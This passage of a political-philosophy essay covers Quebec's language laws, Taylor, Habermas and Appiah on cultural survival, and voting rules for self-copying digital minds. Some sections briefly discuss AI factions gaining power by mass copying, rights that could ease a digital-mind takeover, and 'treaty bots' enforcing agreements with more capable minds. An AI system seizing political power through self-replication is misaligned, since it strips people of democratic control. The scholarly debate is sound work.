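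He adds that many traditions have lasted and won followers in democracies, and he doubts that the number of followers is the right measure of success. A sect of five thousand that keeps its way of life for three centuries has not failed because the country around it has grown to fifty million. However, the historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the traditions we can observe today are the ones that survived.

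### What a Rawlsian state could pay for

Threatened ways of life have little claim on public money under Rawls's principles. Some people believe their religion requires long pilgrimages or magnificent temples, while others need only a quiet room. A state that guaranteed everyone an equally good chance to fulfil their religious duties would have to spend far more on the pilgrims and temple-builders, and Rawls expected this to cause deep religious conflict. For the same reason, he would presumably have rejected a constitutional right to the kind of subsidy Bostrom proposes for eudaemonic agents.

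He is more permissive about ordinary legislation. Once the constitution secures everyone's basic rights, voters may spend public money on grand artistic and scientific projects, or protect a wilderness simply because it is beautiful. Presumably they could also pay for theatres and radio stations in a dying language. But this funding would be optional, so the language would depend on the goodwill of people who do not speak it.

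### Whether the theory favours individualists

Rawls derives his principles from an imagined choice that he calls the original position. In it, people choose the basic rules of their society without knowing their own class, race, religion or aims. They compare the rules by the primary goods each would provide, which are all-purpose goods such as rights, opportunities and income.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in a 1973 review that primary goods are not equally useful for every way of life, and that the theory therefore has a strong individualistic bias. Money and a wide choice of careers help someone who wants to found a company much more than they help a man who wants to grow old in a village where everyone keeps the same fasts. They may even harm the villager by giving his neighbours reasons to leave.

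Rawls thought that critics who called his theory arbitrarily biased towards individualism had misunderstood it. He replied that primary goods are what people need as citizens, and that his theory takes no position on what makes a whole life go well. The villager can believe that fasting together matters more than any career, as long as he does not ask for the constitution to be based on that belief.

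In his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) doubts that we have good reason to separate our political selves from our other convictions in this way. Rawls allows that people may find it unthinkable to stand apart from their faith or community, but he asks them to think of themselves, for political purposes, as free of such prior claims. Sandel objects that a religious duty then counts in politics as just another preference, so that a villager who believes he owes it to his grandparents to keep the fast is treated as someone who would like to keep it.

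Rawls could answer that this separation protects the villager too, because his neighbours cannot force their inherited duties on him. That is a good answer for a small minority, which has the most to fear from other people's convictions, but it is less persuasive for a community that is a majority in its own territory and a minority in the country. Such a community may believe it could keep its way of life if the constitution let it make laws for that purpose. Many French speakers in Quebec have believed this about their language.

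### Schools, work and signs

Quebec adopted its Charter of the French Language, also called Law 101, in 1977. In his 1992 essay *The Politics of Recognition*, the Montreal philosopher Charles Taylor describes and sets out to defend the rules that the province had made by then. Roughly speaking, French-speaking families and immigrants could not send their children to English-language schools, although English-speaking Canadians could; businesses with more than fifty employees had to operate in French; and commercial signs had to be in French only. Quebec has revised its legislation since, including in 2022.

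The school rule bears most directly on the survival of French. In a hypothetical city where English helps people get good jobs, 100 immigrant children start school every year. Even parents who hope French lasts may choose an English school, because the choice may matter a great deal to their child and one child makes almost no difference to the future of the language. If 80 of the 100 families choose English each year, then after 25 years 2,000 of these children will have gone to English schools and 500 to French ones, whereas the rule would send all 2,500 to French schools.

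Bostrom's million people face the same free-rider problem, and a rule that binds everyone solves it, as his levy would. Like the levy, such a rule is harder to justify to people who do not share its aim. Among established residents, the school rule limits French speakers more than English speakers, so the majority was largely restricting its own members. Immigrants who arrived later had to obey the rule but had no vote on it.

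Canada's constitution has included a charter of individual rights since 1982. In *Ford v Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Quebec's requirement that commercial signs be in French only. According to Taylor, the judges agreed that the need to protect French would have justified requiring it on every sign, as long as Quebec also allowed another language beside it.

Quebec's legislature then restored the French-only rule using the constitution's notwithstanding clause, which allows legislatures to override certain rights for a limited period. Quebec used the clause again for its secularism law, Bill 21, which bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols. On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court largely upheld that law, as the Canadian Press reported in *Politicians and civil society react to court ruling on Quebec's Bill 21* (2026). CBA National Magazine's *Supreme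 Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) adds that the judges found the pre-emptive use of the clause valid. A legislature can therefore invoke the clause without waiting to lose in court, which Quebec had done before invoking it over signs.

The case, *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), concerned secularism and did not decide whether any language rule is justified. But it matters for laws that protect a way of life, because a legislature can now shield such a law from the start. Rawls distinguished a constitutional regime, in which laws must respect basic rights, from a procedural democracy, in which anything a majority enacts by the correct steps is law. The clause brings Canada closer to a procedural democracy for the rights it covers. As a check, each use expires, and legislators who want to keep the override must vote for it again.

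### What language statistics can show

Census figures on language are easy to misread as evidence of what laws like these do. Imagine a province with 80 households that speak French and 20 that speak English. If ten of the English-speaking households move away because they dislike the law, the French share rises from 80% to 89%, although nobody has started speaking French. If instead all 100 households stay and 20 more arrive that speak other languages at home, the French share falls to 67%, even if every newcomer's child becomes fluent in French at school.

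A change in the share of people who speak French at home is therefore weak evidence about the law. Researchers would learn more by comparing immigrants' children who started school shortly before the law with those who started shortly after. They could ask which language each group went on to use at work, with friends and with their own children. Even this comparison would miss families who left the province, or never came, because of the law.

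The right measure also depends on what the law is for. If the aim is for all residents to be able to deal with one another and with the government in French, the right measure is how many people can speak it, regardless of the language they use at home. If the aim is for a particular people to keep the culture of its ancestors, the law might still count as a failure in a province full of fluent newcomers. In defending the law, Taylor originally defended the second, more demanding aim.

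### Taylor's case for survival

Taylor takes his account of the opposing view from Dworkin, who distinguished two kinds of moral commitment. People have views about what makes a good life, and they are also committed to treating one another fairly whatever those views are. Dworkin argues that a liberal society unites around fair treatment and adopts no official view of the good life. If it adopted the majority's view, it would in effect tell everyone else that their view was worth less.

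Quebec's governments did not follow this model, since they took it for granted that the survival and flourishing of French culture was good. Taylor considers whether their policy could be made to look neutral if the state treated French as a resource that some people may want to use, and protected it as it protects clean air or green spaces. He replies that this leaves out much of the policy's purpose. Policies of survival "actively seek to create members of the community" because they try to ensure that future generations will go on identifying as French speakers, so they can't be described as merely a service to people who already exist.

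Taylor argues that a society can pursue such a goal and remain liberal. Some goods can only be sought in common, including a language, which nobody can keep going alone. Whether the society is liberal depends on how it treats people who do not share its goal. It must never infringe fundamental liberties, such as life, due process, free speech and the free practice of religion. The state may limit important but less basic entitlements if it has a strong reason. He counts the right to advertise in the language of one's choice among these.

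The sign rule shows how hard it is to draw that line. Taylor lists free speech as a fundamental liberty, and a shopkeeper forbidden to put up a sign in English might reasonably think the rule restricts her speech. If the majority decides which liberties are fundamental, the minority's protection depends on the judgement of the people it needs protection from. Taylor admits there will be tensions, but he thinks they are no worse in principle than those between liberty and equality, which every liberal society has to manage.

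His argument helps a value system that would vanish without protection, provided its followers control a legislature. They may use the schools to pass it on, even if this requires some unequal treatment. The argument does much less for a sect scattered across a continent, because its members are too few in any one place to make the laws. This kind of protection is available only to value systems whose followers already have considerable power somewhere, and those are not necessarily the value systems in most danger.

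### Habermas on cultures and species

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied to Taylor in *Multiculturalism* (Taylor, Appiah and colleagues, 1994), an expanded edition of the book that first included Taylor's essay. He does not object to protecting cultures as such. He argues that people become who they are within a shared culture, so the state cannot protect them as individuals while ignoring that culture. Protecting them may require subsidies, public services or powers of self-government. Indigenous peoples can add a special claim, because the majority took over their country. Habermas thinks the state owes all of this to a culture's members regardless of how anyone rates its achievements.

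In Habermas's view, the state does not owe survival to the culture itself. Conservationists can save a species of bird by managing its habitat, but a culture continues only if the people who grow up in it are persuaded to carry it on. The state can make this possible but cannot guarantee it, because a guarantee would deprive people of the "freedom to say yes or no". Habermas wants later generations to be able to learn from other traditions, convert, or leave altogether.

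He argues that a guarantee wrongs the people whose choices it takes away. He also predicts that it would not work, because rigid ways of life do not last in modern conditions. He points to the ways of life that modernisation crushed, such as those of rural labourers, and to the urban culture of the nineteenth century, which preserved some of its features only by transforming itself.

The prediction seems less secure. Many traditions have lasted for centuries among people who had little real chance to reject them. Habermas limits his claim to reflexive cultures, roughly those whose members can compare them with alternatives and criticise them. But a government determined to keep a culture alive could try to prevent those comparisons, and might succeed for a long time. The objection to such a government is then that it wrongs its people, whether or not it fails. For the same reason, it matters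 that Rawls would have even the most withdrawn sects teach their children that they are free to leave.

Quebec's law looks milder by this standard. A French-speaking adult in Montreal may learn English, marry an English speaker or move to Toronto. The school rule makes her children more likely to use French but doesn't guarantee it. Habermas's objection therefore counts more heavily against Taylor's stated aim of preserving distinctness "not just now but forever" than against the particular rules Taylor defends.

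Habermas also doubts that a separate state would solve the problem. If French speakers formed their own political community, different majorities would reach different decisions, but Quebec would still contain people of other cultures, who would have exchanged an English-speaking majority for a French-speaking one. This is another instance of the boundary problem. Courtois (2000), in *Habermas et la question du nationalisme*, applies Habermas's theory to Quebec and accepts that a state can recognise collective identities without creating collective rights. But he criticises Habermas for treating an open federation as the only reasonable solution and undervaluing national independence as a legitimate ideal for a minority nation.

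### What has to stay the same

A culture can change a great deal and still survive, so anyone who wants to preserve one has to say which parts matter. Chénier (2003), in *Charles Taylor et l'abandon de la survivance*, reports that the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes between a culture's structure, which gives people meaningful options, and its character at a particular time. During the Quiet Revolution, a period of rapid social change in the 1960s, Quebec's culture kept its structure, but much of its character changed. Kymlicka values the structure because it benefits individuals, and sees no need to keep the character fixed for posterity.

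The philosopher Dominique Leydet, whose criticisms Chénier also describes, adds that fixing parts of a culture in place could harm people born into it later, because they would need a living culture to form their own identities. She also thinks it unrealistic to expect a host culture to stay the same as immigrants join it, and worries that Taylor's project would alienate minorities.

Kymlicka's distinction is more helpful for languages than for value systems. People can use French to defend Catholicism or atheism, so the language can outlast a complete change in what its speakers care about. A value system has much less room to change. If a community devoted to contemplation comes to care only about output, its name and buildings may survive, but the aims and standards that defined its value system are gone.

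Taylor himself seems to have changed his argument. Chénier maintains that in a 1999 article in the Montreal newspaper *Le Devoir*, Taylor stopped defending the language laws as a means of survival and argued instead that citizens need a common public language to take part in politics together. This was partly a return to his earlier view that free societies depend on active citizens who identify with their shared institutions.

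The new argument is easier for a liberal to accept because it does not assume that the ancestral culture is better, and immigrants can share its aim as fully as anyone else. Leydet had already suggested that a neutral case for French as a common public language was possible. However, the argument gives little support to most threatened value systems. Citizens need a shared language to argue with one another, but they don't need to share a religion or a love of contemplation, so a government could not use the argument to preserve either.

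### Appiah's doubts about indefinite survival

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who also wrote for the volume by Taylor and colleagues, agrees with Taylor that a liberal state may have collective goals and cannot be purely procedural. But he does not think these goals may include the survival of a culture through indefinite future generations.

To show what people want when they want their culture to survive, he imagines trying to solve Canada's problems by paying a group of unrelated people to carry on French Canadian culture on an island in the South Pacific. The language and customs would continue, but nobody in Quebec would be satisfied. Quebecers want their own descendants to carry the culture on, so they are asking something of particular people who have not yet had a chance to agree.

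Appiah compares this wish with that of some families of Indian origin in Britain who want their daughters to accept arranged marriages. If a daughter resists, liberals think the state should not let her parents impose the marriage, because her autonomy matters. Appiah sees no reason to drop this principle when a whole generation wants to impose a way of life on the next, and he thinks it applies even more strongly to later generations. Taylor could reply that choosing a school for a child is much less drastic than choosing a husband for an adult. That seems right, and it is a reason to judge each measure separately instead of approving or rejecting survival as a general aim.

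The harder problem, which Appiah acknowledges, is that children do not begin with values of their own. Adults have to give them some, and can to some extent raise them to want to keep the culture. If Quebec's school rule works and the grandchildren of today's immigrants approve of it, their approval will do little to justify the rule, because the rule helped to produce it. If the province had instead let everyone choose English schools, the grandchildren might have grown up in English and approved of that. No policy would let children form their preferences first and then choose the school that suits them.

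So a state cannot respect children's autonomy simply by leaving them alone. It also matters whether they can later examine and reject what they learned. A French school leaves that possibility open if it teaches English well and discusses other ways of life instead of hiding them. Appiah thinks the state should help protect this ability, sometimes against parents, churches and communities. He expects a culture to survive if each generation makes it into something the next wants to keep.

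He also worries about how recognition affects people who remain in a group. Collective identities come with what he calls scripts, ideas about how a proper member of the group behaves. A law meant to protect a culture may strengthen its script and make life harder for members who want to live by only part of it. For example, a woman might love the French language but dislike almost everything else that her neighbours regard as properly French.

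Neither Habermas nor Appiah would let a state preserve a value system that its own future members had considered and rejected. But the island that failed to satisfy Quebec might satisfy Bostrom's million people, who wanted eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future and did not insist that these be their own descendants. They could pay willing strangers to live that way, so no existing community would have to bind its children to it. Any children the strangers had would need to be free to leave the island, so the arrangement would last only as long as enough people in each generation chose to stay or to come.

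## Majority votes when voters can copy themselves

Quebec could pass its language laws because French speakers already made up most of its voters. No party can create a majority of human voters in the weeks before an election, but a party might be able to if the voters are digital minds (minds that run on computers).

Suppose a country has 100 million voters, and a faction of one million digital minds wants all public money spent on more computers. Every member, old or new, copies itself once a day, each copy gets a vote, and nobody else copies. After six days the faction has 64 million votes against everyone else's 99 million. On the seventh day it has 128 million and wins, though nobody has changed their mind. Even a single mind that copied itself this way could outvote 100 million others on the 27th day, if it could get the hardware.

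Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that ordinary democratic principles would give such a population control of the state, including welfare payments and the system of property rights. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, in *Keynote Address* (2018), illustrates the same choice with an AI that says it is a person, which nobody can disprove. It asks for the right to procreate, which it does by generating new versions of itself, and the right to vote. Calo thinks a democracy could grant either request but not both.

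### Equal status and different rules

Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles that make it hard to justify denying digital minds the vote, though that would be the simplest way to stop voters from gaining votes by copying themselves. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they run on. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence. A faithful upload of a schoolteacher would therefore have the same moral status as the teacher, and so would a copy of the upload made this morning.

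*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay for Arb Research, points out that the substrate principle covers only beings with the same conscious experience. Someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) try to avoid the dispute about consciousness by starting from Rawls's political idea of a person, on which anyone with a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good is a full member of society. They argue that neither capacity requires consciousness. They think that no current AI system has both, but that developers may soon be able to build one that does. Such a system would have a claim to citizenship even if nobody ever found out whether it felt anything.

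Equal status does not always require equal treatment. In Bostrom and Shulman's example, two patients matter equally, but doctors might still give a life-saving treatment to the younger one because she has more to gain. The Arb Research essay similarly points out that many states pay disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and that few people call this unfair.

Shulman and Bostrom test whether treating digital minds differently is fair or prejudiced by asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans with the same abilities. They imagine that people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably limit the reactor's use, because otherwise a few enthusiasts could bankrupt the welfare system. If people could duplicate themselves, countries would probably also amend their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever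 could afford the most clones. If such limits would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

This is a good way to catch prejudice against machines, but it is less useful for judging whether a rule is fair to copies. Anyone who imagines the reactor naturally takes the position of a parent or a taxpayer, and the babies might see things differently. So it also helps to look at each rule from the position of a copy who has been alive for twenty years, has her own work, friends and opinions, and has to obey the same laws as everyone else.

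### One vote shared among copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. In *Ideas wanted*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about democracy among uploads, one contributor proposed a version of this and pointed out that total voting power would stay constant. If copies begin with their original's opinions, the political balance would shift only when someone changed their mind. In the example, each member of the faction would have 1/128 of a vote on the seventh day, and the faction would still have a million votes in all.

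If all the copies share one vote, election officials also do not need to decide how many persons the group contains. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that that question has a clear answer, and note that an artificial person might split into many duplicates and later merge them.

Whether this is fair to the copies depends partly on what voting is for. Tännsjö contrasts a model of democracy on which votes add up people's interests with an epistemic model, on which voting is roughly a way to find the right answer. On the epistemic model, identical copies contribute very little. If 101 voters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the 101 are copies who always reach the same conclusion, the majority is right only 60% of the time. On the interests model, each copy should count from the first day, because a law can improve or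 ruin each copy's life.

As copies grow apart, both models count against making them share one vote. Suppose a woman called Ana makes 127 copies of herself at the age of thirty. Twenty years later, one of the 128 is a judge, one writes songs, and several no longer speak to each other. Their judgements are now partly independent, yet each has less than 1% of a vote. In a country where ten billion copies descended from 1,000 originals lived alongside 100 million people who had never copied themselves, the copies would make up 99% of the population but cast 0.001% of the votes.

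The best defence of making copies share one vote is that they agreed to it. Bostrom and Shulman note that the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and they suggest that closely related copies might similarly share rights and responsibilities. If Ana accepted the rule before she copied herself, all 128 copies remember accepting it, whereas most citizens never agreed to their constitution. But a promise made at thirty seems a poor reason to give someone 1/128 of a vote for the next three centuries. The defence also does not apply to minds that someone copied by force or designed from scratch, and a company that designs a mind has no vote to share with it.

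Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion proposed replacing elected leaders with a composite mind built from memories everyone sends in. The builders would merge duplicate memories, so making copies would bring no extra influence. Ana's copies would presumably gain representation as their experiences diverged, which they would not with a shared vote. However, whoever assembled the composite would have far more power than any voter.

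### Waiting periods

A country could instead make new copies wait before they vote, as children do. Contributors to the same discussion thought this would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards. But a patient faction could make its copies early enough to complete the waiting period. *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences* describes a hypothetical seventeen-year-old AI that wants to be president of the United States and makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, the AI is 35, old enough to be president, and its copies are old enough to vote.

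A waiting period would help more if the copies developed their own opinions during it. But as one contributor objected, people could design minds that don't diverge, and another thought that any required percentage of difference would be too easy to fake. Someone else suggested giving copies the vote once they had absorbed the values of the rest of the population. That would defeat the purpose of letting them vote, because a government that decides how a copy's politics must differ from its original's could just as well choose the policy without an election.

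The length of the wait also depends on whose time we measure. During an 18-year wait, a mind that runs at ten times human speed experiences 180 years under laws it has no say in. If the state counted experienced time instead, the same mind could vote in less than two calendar years, and a rich faction could shorten the wait by buying faster computers.

Copies of adults have the best complaint against a waiting period. Children have to wait to vote because they lack knowledge and experience, but a copy of a forty-year-old judge knows as much about politics on her first day as the judge. Still, her exclusion would end, whereas one of Ana's copies might never have more than 1/128 of a vote. A short wait would be a fairly small wrong, similar to the residence requirement that many countries set for immigrants, but it would do little to stop the faction.

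### Limits on making voters

The other way out of the dilemma is to regulate reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring prospective parents to post a bond that covers their offspring's needs, or handing out permits under a quota. A bond would stop people from leaving the public to support the minds they make, but a rich faction could pay it and still take over the electorate. A quota would limit the number of new votes. If the faction of one million could grow by only 2% a year while everyone else's numbers stayed the same, it would need about 232 years to outnumber them.

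A quota on copies allows every legally made copy to have a full vote immediately, but it restricts people who want to make more. *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences* argues that American courts would strike down a limit on AI reproduction, just as they would rightly reject a limit for people of one race. That comparison seems right for a law that singles out AIs, but it is weaker for one that allows every citizen the same number of new minds per decade. Few humans would ever notice such a limit, but it would apply to any who gained the means to exceed it.

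Enforcement is a more serious problem. A contributor to *Ideas wanted* predicted that licensing would lead either to a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or to an illegal underworld that the government brutally repressed. He compared licensing to copyright law applied to sentient beings, and thought it would require government control of all software and hardware. Bostrom and Shulman accept part of this. They say society would need to be able to monitor privately owned computers, partly to protect minds that someone might imprison or abuse there. They suggest digital inspectors that search a machine, report only whether a crime is taking place, and then forget the search. This might protect privacy, but a government that controlled the inspectors could still ignore its supporters' illegal copies and prosecute everyone else's.

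Some illegal copies would exist anyway. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that minds made by illegal mass copying might be given less political power than similar minds made legally, to reduce the incentive to make them and limit the consequences. They think this is compatible with equal moral status because the reason for it is practical. But it would penalize the copies, who have done nothing wrong. Many legal systems used to give fewer rights to children born outside marriage, and many have since decided that this was unfair.

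It would be fairer to punish the creator, but this is difficult when the creator is also a copy. One LessWrong contributor proposed transferring the creator's property and rights to the illegal copy. Others replied that an upload about to copy itself has no reason to care whether it ends up as the original or the copy, and that a hundred copies would each inherit only a hundredth of what the creator had. The state might let illegal copies vote and deduct those copies from the creator's future quota. That could work for a few dozen copies, but 127 million made in a week would vote to abolish the quota. A temporary limit on their votes is easier to defend in such an emergency, because everyone else would otherwise lose their political power.

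### Separate chambers, or no vote

A constitution could also give humans and digital minds separate legislative chambers and require both to approve new laws. Neither group could then outvote the other, however large it grew. Votes would have unequal weight, but some democracies already accept this. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, elects as many US senators as California, with about 39 million.

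The copying problem would return inside the digital chamber. If ten million digital minds elected it and the faction made up one million of them, daily doubling would give the faction 16 million votes against 9 million on the fourth day. The digital minds who had not copied themselves would suffer most, because they would be outvoted in their only chamber. Separate chambers are also hard to reconcile with the substrate principle. A woman who uploaded herself after a stroke would have to change chambers, although none of her opinions had changed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider a more complete separation, in which humans and artificial persons live under different constitutions and deal with each other much as nations do. They leave open whether individuals could choose which constitution to live under.

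Some recent writers would give digital minds other rights before the vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over by giving them more legitimate power. *personhood for digital minds is good*, a post on LessWrong, compares digital minds to corporations, which can own things and lobby officials but cannot vote. The post doubts that giving digital minds the vote would be good yet, because nobody has the tools to stop copied minds from flooding an election.

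The comparison with corporations overlooks that the people who own and run a corporation usually have votes of their own, while a digital mind without a vote may have nobody to vote on its behalf. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an AI called Emma whose mind is similar to an ordinary adult's. She has to follow legal and economic rules she had no part in making, and the company that built her does not even let her develop political views, for fear of angering customers. The paper calls this wrongful disenfranchisement. The risk of copying may be a reason to limit the number of Emmas, but it is a weak reason to deny her a vote when there is only one of her.

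Politics may be moving towards excluding AI systems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that since 2022 a dozen US states have considered bills that would deny them legal personhood in advance. The median forecast among experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) was that half of citizens would want digital minds to have basic protection from harm, and that only 30% would want them to have further civil rights.

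### Electorates that choose their successors

Bostrom and Shulman warn that if nobody regulates the reproduction of digital minds, evolution will favour whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run, overriding the values of existing governments and electorates. Even the faction that won on the seventh day could soon lose to a group that copied itself twice a day. So almost every group of voters, including most of those that want to multiply, has its own reason to accept some limit.

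But a majority that controls reproduction can use it to stay in power. Suppose a party with 55 million supporters and 45 million opponents passes a law that gives reproduction permits only to its supporters, whose numbers then grow by 2% a year. If the new minds vote as their creators do, the party has two thirds of the electorate after about 25 years, which is enough to amend many constitutions, and 71% after 35 years. Most voters would then approve of the permit law, but this would be an unusually direct case of survivors' approval, since many of them would exist only because of the law.

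Shulman and Bostrom consider something similar for a more sympathetic purpose, which is to let humans keep certain protections and a modest share of resources even when digital minds vastly outnumber them. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of digital minds who live very well and want to preserve this arrangement, including when they design later generations. They ask whether it would be wrong to engineer the new minds' preferences to secure their consent, since many people would object to engineering a child's loyalties through its genes.

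They note two differences between engineering a child and programming a digital mind. A child has inclinations that its parents did not choose, but whoever programs a mind must choose something, so they may as well choose well. An engineered child might also have deeper wishes that conflict with the implanted ones, whereas a programmer might be able to avoid such conflict in a digital mind.

Creators have to choose some traits for the minds they make, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks they should have no influence at all. But choosing that a mind will be curious or cheerful is different from choosing that it will vote for its creator's privileges. Without inner conflict, the new minds might be content, but their votes would still be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair to them. Bostrom and Shulman themselves say that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone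 has engineered it.

Human electorates already choose some of their successors. Citizens decide who may immigrate and who may become a citizen, and their schools influence how the next generation thinks. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer defended the right of political communities to control admission, but argued that they must offer citizenship to the guest workers they let in. By the same reasoning, it would be better to limit the creation of minds than to create them and deny them the vote. The comparison is imperfect, because a would-be immigrant already exists and may have strong reasons to come, while a mind that nobody has made cannot complain of exclusion. Immigrants also arrive with opinions their hosts did not choose, which makes them much less useful to someone trying to build a majority.

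The literature on who belongs in the electorate offers some guidance on who should control such limits. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius answers the complaint that the all-affected principle would require a different electorate for every decision. He agrees that the principle would be hopeless as a procedure, but says we can still use it as an ideal for judging procedures. By that ideal, the permit law is plainly defective, because it affects the party's opponents at least as much as its supporters and steadily reduces the opponents' influence.

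The ideal is less helpful about minds that do not exist yet. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that it should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which may mean everyone everywhere. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends this as the only coherent reading, but adds that the principle then cannot be used to draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. If it covered every mind that someone might create, it would include the faction's future copies and an equal number of copies of the faction's opponents, and their votes would cancel out. The paper also notes that if people have a right to take part because their interests are at stake, it is not obvious that their votes should be equal. Pensions, for example, may matter little to minds that do not age. But someone would have to measure those interests, and a governing majority would be tempted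 to understate its opponents' interests.

A quota would be harder to abuse if every citizen received the same number of permits and nobody could sell them. Preventing creators from fixing their copies' political views would also help, since Habermas's demand that people be free to accept or reject what they inherit seems to apply to copies too. Even so, the rule would favour people who want copies over people who do not. The faction of one million could still have its majority after 232 years, though its members might by then disagree about how to use it.

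## A negotiated division of the reachable universe

A vote usually produces one policy for everyone, so the losing side may get nothing it wanted. Groups with different values could instead agree to divide the available resources, and each could use its share as it liked. This often works badly on Earth, where the groups live on the same streets and want the same land. But the part of the universe our descendants could reach is so large that a tiny share of it might satisfy many groups.

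### Everything, nothing, or almost everything

Shulman and Bostrom consider a conflict between humans and what they call super-beneficiaries, digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can. Such a mind might need very little to live on, think thousands of times faster than a brain, or feel pleasures more intense than any human has felt. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

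The reachable universe could be divided so that super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of it and ordinary humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, would think this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might think it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because even their small fraction would be very large. If the reachable universe contained 10^21 stars, 0.01% would be more than twelve million stars for each of eight billion people.

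Suppose the two sides could toss a coin for everything instead. If each rates total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0, their ratings are:

| Outcome | Total utilitarians | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0 | 100 |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100 | 0 |
| Coin toss between these two | 50 | 50 |
| Sharing, 99.99% to 0.01% | 99.99 | 90 |

Both sides do far better by sharing. Gambling would be better for humans only if their chance of winning everything were above 90%, and for the utilitarians only if theirs were above 99.99%. Someone on neither side who is unsure which moral view is right also has a reason to support sharing, as a hedge against being wrong.

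A side that is sure to win has no such incentive, so the best time to make the agreement is before anyone knows who will win. Shulman and Bostrom think making the agreement last is harder, because a strict total utilitarian who controlled 99.99% of the universe would still see a small gain in taking the rest. They suggest that "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement, could help. If the less capable party designs the bot and the more capable party inspects it, neither has to fear a hidden feature that it cannot detect. But this works only if the less capable party can design a good enough bot, and humans dealing with much cleverer minds might not be able to.

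### When sharing gains nothing

Humans rate their 0.01% so highly because the first few million stars matter much more to them than the next few million. If they instead wanted as many human civilisations as possible and valued every star equally, they would rate 0.01% of the universe at 0.01 on the same scale, and they would rate the coin toss 5,000 times higher.

A more even split would not help if both sides felt this way and wanted different things. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines an agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If the paperclip maker has a two-thirds chance of winning everything in a fight, it can expect two thirds of its maximum, the same as it would get from a guaranteed two thirds of the resources. The staple maker is likewise indifferent between a guaranteed third and a one-third chance of everything. Their only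 reason to agree is to avoid whatever the fight would destroy.

Some agents would prefer fighting to dividing the matter, though Tomasik thinks they are rare. His example is an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. To this agent, a 50% chance of using all the matter M for one brain is worth M²/2, while half the matter for certain is worth only M²/4.

Lloyd finds the same limit in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, where the parties are moral theories that one person is unsure about. In one example, a banker is 60% confident in a theory that favours giving to global health charities and 40% confident in one that favours protecting future generations from climate change. Lloyd treats the theories as two people who own 60% and 40% of her donations and may trade with each other. Each wants only to fund its own cause, so neither has anything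 to offer the other, and the donations stay split 60/40.

The two theories can trade once Lloyd adds another resource, such as working time. If one theory mainly wants more climate research and the other mainly wants more money for health charities, the climate theory can buy working hours from the health theory. Tomasik's agents could also trade if one needed iron-rich planets and the other needed starlight. Two agents that value each extra unit as much as the last can therefore still benefit from an agreement, as long as they do not both want the same units.

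### Moral trade

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

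People who disagree completely about one issue can trade if they agree about another. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. They agree to send both donations to Oxfam instead. Ord points out that this can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. In that case, Rebecca believes the two campaign donations together would do as much good as $500 spent on her side. She should prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam as long as she thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar in her campaign.

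In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply this idea to the far future. They are pessimistic about nearly everyone coming to share the right values, but more hopeful about bargains between people who still disagree. If most people want a pleasant world of a familiar kind and a small group wants as much well-being as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the small group all the other reachable galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they hoped for.

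This bargain works because the groups care about different places. Moorhouse and MacAskill list other differences that would allow trade. Some groups may want planets they can live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions. Impatient groups could take goods that are available soon and leave more for patient ones. Cautious groups could take nearby resources and leave the distant galaxies, which aliens may already have settled, to groups willing to take the risk. Advanced AI could help by finding unnoticed deals and making unbreakable contracts.

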